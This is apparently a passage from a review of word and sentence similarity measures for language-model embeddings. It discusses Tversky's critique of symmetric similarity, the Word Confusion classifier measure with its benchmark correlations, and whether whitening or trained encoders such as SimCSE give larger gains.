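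Tversky also questions whether similarity carries over from one pair to the next. Jamaica is similar to Cuba in location, and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike. Cosine similarity can't reproduce this pattern when the first two similarities are high. If Cuba has a cosine of 0.9 with both Jamaica and Russia, then Jamaica and Russia must have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other. Contextual embeddings can avoid this constraint, unlike models with one fixed vector per word, because "Cuba" can have different vectors in texts about beaches and about communism.

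The last objection is that similarity depends on the alternatives. When students were asked which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky argues that replacing Poland with Norway changed how people grouped the countries, which made different features relevant.

But most of this shift has a simpler explanation. Norway attracted 26% of the choices, and many of the people who chose it might otherwise have picked Sweden. The combined Nordic share fell only from 49% to 40%. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a mixed result for the 2014 replication by Evers and Lakens. They found an average effect of 4.75%, but the part due to regrouping was only 0.41% and not statistically significant. The evidence for asymmetry is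 broader, since Tversky also found it with geometric figures, letters and Morse code signals.

### Similarity as confusion

*Rethinking Word Similarity* (Zhou and colleagues) proposes a measure called Word Confusion. Following Tversky, it lets similarity depend on the order of comparison and on a chosen set of features. To compare "burgundy" with basic colours, the method trains a simple classifier to recognise "red", "green" and "blue" from their BERT vectors in sentences containing those words. It then applies the classifier to a vector for "burgundy" and takes the probability assigned to "red" as the similarity of "burgundy" to "red".

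For the benchmarks, every word in the dataset was a class, and the input was a word's average vector over Wikipedia sentences. These are the Spearman correlations with human ratings:

| Dataset | Cosine | Word Confusion |
|---|---|---|
| MEN | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The gain on WordSim-353 is large, but it is measured against a weak cosine baseline. Zhou and colleagues averaged BERT's last four layers and didn't standardise the vectors, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Gupta and Jaggi got 0.701 on WordSim-353 and 0.522 on SimLex-999 with ordinary cosines from BERT's best layer for each dataset. The comparison is rough because the versions of BERT and the sentences differ, but choosing a better layer may help more than changing the measure. The classifier may also improve the score simply by giving less weight to the large coordinates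 that dominate the cosine, which standardisation does without a classifier.

Word Confusion can score a pair of words differently in each direction. It assigns a higher probability to "animal" for a "cat" vector than to "cat" for an "animal" vector, which matches the human pattern. But Zhou and colleagues don't test such differences against directional ratings, so it is unclear how often the differences match human judgments.

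A researcher can also choose the classes to suit a specific question. Zhou and colleagues used one set of French words for the people and another for the state to trace "révolution" through parliamentary speeches from 1789 to 1793. The word's associations shifted from popular action towards government action, and the change appeared first in "contre-révolution".

Word Confusion had an average F1 of 0.86 on five tasks that involved classifying words by properties such as sentiment or grammatical gender, compared with 0.83 for the best of three cosine methods. That cosine method did better on two of the five tasks. Word Confusion needs example sentences and a new classifier for each set of classes, and its probabilities depend on which classes are included, so scores from different sets can't be compared directly.

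### Which gains are large enough to matter?

Whitening has the best support among the new measures. It raised the average for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT by 0.04 to 0.08 without using any ratings, which is enough to matter for anyone who must use raw sentence vectors. The learned metric brought larger gains on new words, but only for BERT. The gains from recos extend to 11 models but are too small to affect most uses. Zhou and colleagues tested Word Confusion only with BERT, and Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues tested length discounting only with BERT.

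If a trained encoder is available, using it usually helps more than changing the measure. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, unsupervised SimCSE with ordinary cosine improved on BERT's raw sentence vectors about twice as much as whitening did.
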